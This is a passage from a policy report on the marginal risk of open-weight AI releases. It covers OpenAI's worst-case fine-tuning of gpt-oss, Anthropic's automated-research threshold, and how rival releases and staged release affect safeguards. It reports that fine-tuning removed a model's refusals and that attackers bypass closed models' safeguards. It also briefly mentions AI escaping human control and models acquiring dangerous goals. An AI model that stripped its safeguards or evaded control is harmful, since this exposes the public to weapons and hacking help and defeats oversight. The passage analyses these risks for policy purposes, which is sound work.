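| What the amateurs could have used instead | Successes without Birch's model | Difference Birch's model makes |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary hacking tools | 2 | 28 more |
| The best open-weight model already published | 24 | 6 more |
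| A closed model with working safeguards | 10 | 20 more |
| The same closed model with its safeguards bypassed | 60 | None |

Birch's model makes an amateur fifteen times as likely to succeed as someone without AI, but Birch could still truthfully claim that it is far less dangerous than the best closed model.

The most realistic baseline is what each attacker would have used without the release. Suppose half the amateurs can bypass the closed model's safeguards and the rest would use the older open-weight model. Then 42 succeed before Birch's release and 45 after it, because only those using the older model switch to the new one. The estimated increase depends heavily on how often safeguards fail. Kapoor and colleagues warn assessors not to assume that a closed release is safe, and advise them to examine how well its defences work.

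This method suits diffusion better than acceleration. If no other system can do a task, assessors can compare the model only with people who lack the capability, and may not know what to look for. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known threats. It also has no way of weighing a release's risks against its benefits.

The NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, when nobody can withdraw the weights. The agency still recommended monitoring instead of restrictions. Its advice, listed in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, included tracking the lag between closed and open models and keeping the option to impose restrictions later.

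### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made several of these comparisons before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible. Testing only the version OpenAI planned to publish would have missed what attackers could do by fine-tuning it.

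The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further in two fields.

For biology, the model learned to use a web browser while answering questions, and practised finding mistakes that o3 had inserted into laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, hacking puzzles in which a player has to recover hidden text. OpenAI blocked websites that contained the solutions.

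The table compares the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference |
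| Troubleshooting of unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both failed completely without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not "substantially advance the frontier". They used "frontier" partly to mean the best open-weight models. In this report, the frontier also includes closed models such as o3, which gpt-oss generally trailed. The release therefore looked like diffusion, with a small gain over what people could already download.

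The comparison with o3 also served as a test of absolute risk, meaning the danger a model poses regardless of what else is available. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level, so a model that did no better was probably below it too.

OpenAI compared the models' biology skills using a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. Wallace and colleagues treated this version's performance as an upper limit on what attackers could get from o3 by defeating its safeguards. If those safeguards stop most attackers, gpt-oss adds more risk than the comparison suggests, for the same reason that Birch's model does.

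The comparison with open-weight models has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or Alibaba's models for biology, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. In cybersecurity, they found that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 but did not compare it with other open-weight models, so their results don't show whether it was the best hacking model that anyone could download.

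More training on puzzles hardly improved the model's hacking because it did little to correct general weaknesses. The model still managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Attackers could compensate by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching source code in private, but would risk being noticed when attacking a live system.

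OpenAI ran the study on a model it wanted to release, which is a reason for caution. Wallace and colleagues are fairly open about its limits, such as small training datasets, simple tools and uncertain scores. They tested only two of the three dangers OpenAI tracked. They left out self-improvement, a model's ability to help build better AI, because they considered gpt-oss far from dangerous at it and thought a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

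### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Companies assess acceleration most directly when they evaluate AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities improve dramatically faster and automated research is probably the cause.

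The second condition requires progress at twice the normal rate. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the change, and that progress will accelerate further. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

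Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its computing power and triples the efficiency of its methods each year, which together have the same effect as nine times as much compute. At double the rate, a year's progress would be worth

9² = 81

times as much compute. In the earlier worked example, the company would reach capability Y after six months instead of twelve. The 10% gain in efficiency that an open release might provide brought Y forward by only one month.

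Researchers can become much more productive without AI progress speeding up as much. Anthropic (2026) revised the policy in April to clarify that it measures the progress of AI capabilities, not the productivity of its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports figures from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Employees with access to the best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the company's benchmark scores had grown only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

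That estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a rate of 1.9 would mean that effective compute grows 65-fold a year instead of ninefold, with a range from 27-fold to 470-fold. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called the figure uncertain.

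Anthropic's position changed over the autumn of 2026. The company first told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In early November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

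On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment concluding that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself had probably not met the threshold. The two positions are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected progress.

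This threshold has little to do with release. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the speed-up were unreleased, so Anthropic could cross the threshold while outsiders had no access to those models. The company's planned response, which is also mostly internal, includes logging all important AI development work, improving security against the best-equipped attackers, and looking for signs that models have acquired dangerous goals.

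Anthropic did consider acceleration when it decided how much of METR's report to make public. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that the company had removed a lot of material, both because it was commercially sensitive and because details of what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. Removing it makes the result harder to check and benefits Anthropic commercially. But the concern about acceleration is reasonable, since a leading rival can learn more from a description of a method than from a model weaker than its own.

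Unlike publishing gpt-oss, publishing the weights of a model that could do much of Anthropic's research would give other laboratories an automated research team. The diffusion of that one capability could therefore accelerate the development of many others. An assessor who checked only whether the model helped with weapons or hacking would miss this effect.

### Whether a rival's release changes the rules

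A company that has found a dangerous capability in its model has to decide whether to keep strict safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model without them. Most large developers have kept some freedom to change their safeguards in that situation.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific. It said that the company's adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

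Anthropic's earlier policies promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, its policy has separated the safeguards it plans to apply regardless of what competitors do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter ones only if it is confident other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers this better than retaining promises the company would not honour, but says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic and other companies behave.

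Under these clauses, one company's release can become a reason for others to lower their standards. OpenAI's conditions reduce this risk, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Anthropic's approach protects the safeguards in its own plan but makes stricter safeguards hard to achieve without an agreement or a law.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 included a comparison with other technology in its definition of risk. Its highest category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and Meta would stop developing such a model. If a model gave significant help without making the attack possible, Meta would keep it in-house. Because of the word "uniquely", a model could leave the highest category if someone else released an equally dangerous one. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against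 this framework.

Companies can use the same danger levels for open and closed models, but a given level has stricter consequences for an open release. Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to the harm gpt-oss would add than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do so little once the weights were public. In its industry recommendations, Anthropic asks developers to show that attackers would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe even if they stole and modified a model. Anyone who downloads published weights has what a thief would get, so a developer could meet that standard for an open release only if the model were still safe after modification.

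The European Union's AI Act also applies to both kinds of model. It exempts many open-source models from paperwork, but not those that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The act's voluntary Code of Practice dates from July 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recognises that developers can't easily monitor open weights after release, and encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users.

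A rival's release can remove one of a developer's duties under the Code. Developers normally have to protect the weights of systemic-risk models from theft, but the Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is a sensible use of marginal risk, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But it works only if the comparison covers every dangerous task, because a model can be close to the frontier on one task and far behind on another, as the measurements of GLM-5.2 show.

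The American government relies mainly on AI companies to police themselves. President Trump cancelled the previous administration's reporting requirements in January 2025, and ETV Bharat reports that his administration has encouraged self-regulation. Dario Amodei has proposed much stronger rules. Mathur lists independent testing, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of development. The last two would regulate acceleration directly, which release rules cannot do when a company uses its best models only in-house.

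### Small steps that add up

Critics of marginal risk object that its baseline moves with every release. Suppose a rule lets a developer publish a model if it increases successful attacks by no more than 10% over the best open-weight model already available. Every release complies. After 25 of them, the number of successful attacks has risen by a factor of

1.1²⁵ ≈ 11

although no single developer did anything the rule forbids. Two developers could even take turns, each pointing to the other's latest model as its excuse.

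Wallace and colleagues similarly warned about their own method, advising developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release clearly increased the risk. The NTIA likewise said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

Defenders of using marginal risk can reply that blocking one release prevents only the harm that release would have added. If a regulator had blocked the 25th model, attackers would still have had the 24th, and successful attacks would have fallen by only about 9%. Defences can also improve between releases, as Firefox's did when Mozilla began shipping updates more often, so the increases in risk don't simply add up. A strict rule for one developer may also send its users to another.

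A fixed baseline prevents the gradual drift. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which covers models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. To judge what the team could do without the model, Anthropic suggests imagining a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. That way, later releases by competitors don't make a dangerous model look harmless.

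But a fixed baseline is less useful for deciding about a single release. If a model as dangerous as Birch's has been public for a year, Birch's model may fail a comparison with 2023 even though withholding it would protect hardly anyone. The reply is therefore convincing for a single developer whose model adds little, but not for a government that can set rules for all developers. A government can act before the first of the 25 releases, so it needs to consider their combined effect.

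Combining the two comparisons avoids most of the problem. A developer could freely publish a model that falls below a fixed danger level. Above that level, the developer would have to show that the model adds very little risk and that the total risk remains acceptable. The danger level would still be hard to choose, and someone would have to check the developer's claims.

### Keeping open models behind the frontier

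When assessments compare an open model with stronger closed ones, a model that trails the frontier is easier to publish than one that leads it. In August 2025, AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it trailed the company's closed models, and that Meta had suggested it might not publish its most advanced future systems. It objected that this practice was becoming an industry norm on weak evidence.

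It argued that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only if there is convincing evidence of an unacceptable risk and the risk cannot be reduced in a less burdensome way. At the time, experts disagreed about how likely AI was to escape human control, and about whether it helped hackers more than defenders. Strict rules would also be harder for open developers to follow than for closed developers, because open developers cannot control a model after releasing it.

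The other half of the argument is about concentration of power. AI Frontiers compares a future in which open models always lag behind to feudalism, with businesses and public agencies renting their tools from a few companies. It favors other safeguards, such as banks that block fraudulent payments, suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons, and independent tests before release.

The evidence of dangerous capabilities is much stronger now. AISI has since measured how far open-weight models get in simulated attacks, and GLM-5.3 has broken into real versions of Firefox. These tests don't measure how much harm criminals have caused with the models, so part of the objection still stands.

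Özcan and colleagues reject the demand for clear evidence of harm before anyone acts. They point out that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not prove that open models are safe, and that nobody can undo a mistaken release. This argument is most persuasive for a capability that no public system has had before. It is much weaker for a model that matches one people can already download, because waiting for more evidence then protects very few people.

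How much a gap concentrates power depends on its length. With a gap of five to ten months, a hospital can still run a capable model on its own computers, though a trading firm may lose money to rivals with a better one. A permanent ban on open models above some capability level would be far more serious, since people who rely on open models would never catch up. Open weights are only a partial remedy, because Kapoor and colleagues expect them to increase competition among businesses that build on AI models, but not in the concentrated market for chips.

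The two sides disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. AI Frontiers places it on those who want restrictions, while Özcan and colleagues place it on developers who want to release very capable models. Both support testing before release, so a rule requiring independent tests could give each side much of what it argues for. They would still disagree about what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

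### Release in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access based on how safe a developer can show its model to be. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, just as only vetted users can access medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model through a protected service without receiving the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open release.

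Giving weights to approved researchers is also risky, because one leak is enough to make the weights public. Meta restricted access to its first Llama model in 2023, but the weights soon spread online. A service that keeps the weights on the developer's computers is safer, but it is closer to a closed release and wouldn't help a hospital that can't send its data outside.

Developers could offer the public more if they could build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues describe attempts to make models resist tampering or forget dangerous knowledge, but consider these methods immature. OpenAI tried to keep some of this knowledge out of gpt-oss by training it on only about half as much of certain biological data. Its biology results were still about what Wallace and colleagues would have expected from a comparable model trained on the full amount.

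A developer can also delay the release of the weights. Selected defenders could use the model first, and the public could download it after a set period or once defences were ready. Z.ai did this on a small scale when it announced GLM-5.3 about two weeks before publishing the weights. Two weeks is enough time to repair some software but far too little to replace a hospital's old computers.

The right delay depends on what defenders need to do. In the earlier example, defences took nine months to build and an open-weight model arrived after seven. If the developer had waited two more months, the defences would have been ready at release. A fixed date is simple and gives users certainty. Releasing only when the defences are ready protects people better if the work runs late, but it also gives the developer or regulator an excuse to postpone the release indefinitely.

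Delaying a release gives defenders extra time only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. Moonshot and DeepSeek released strong open-weight models four days apart in April 2026, so a two-month delay by either company would have given defenders almost no extra time unless the other had also waited.
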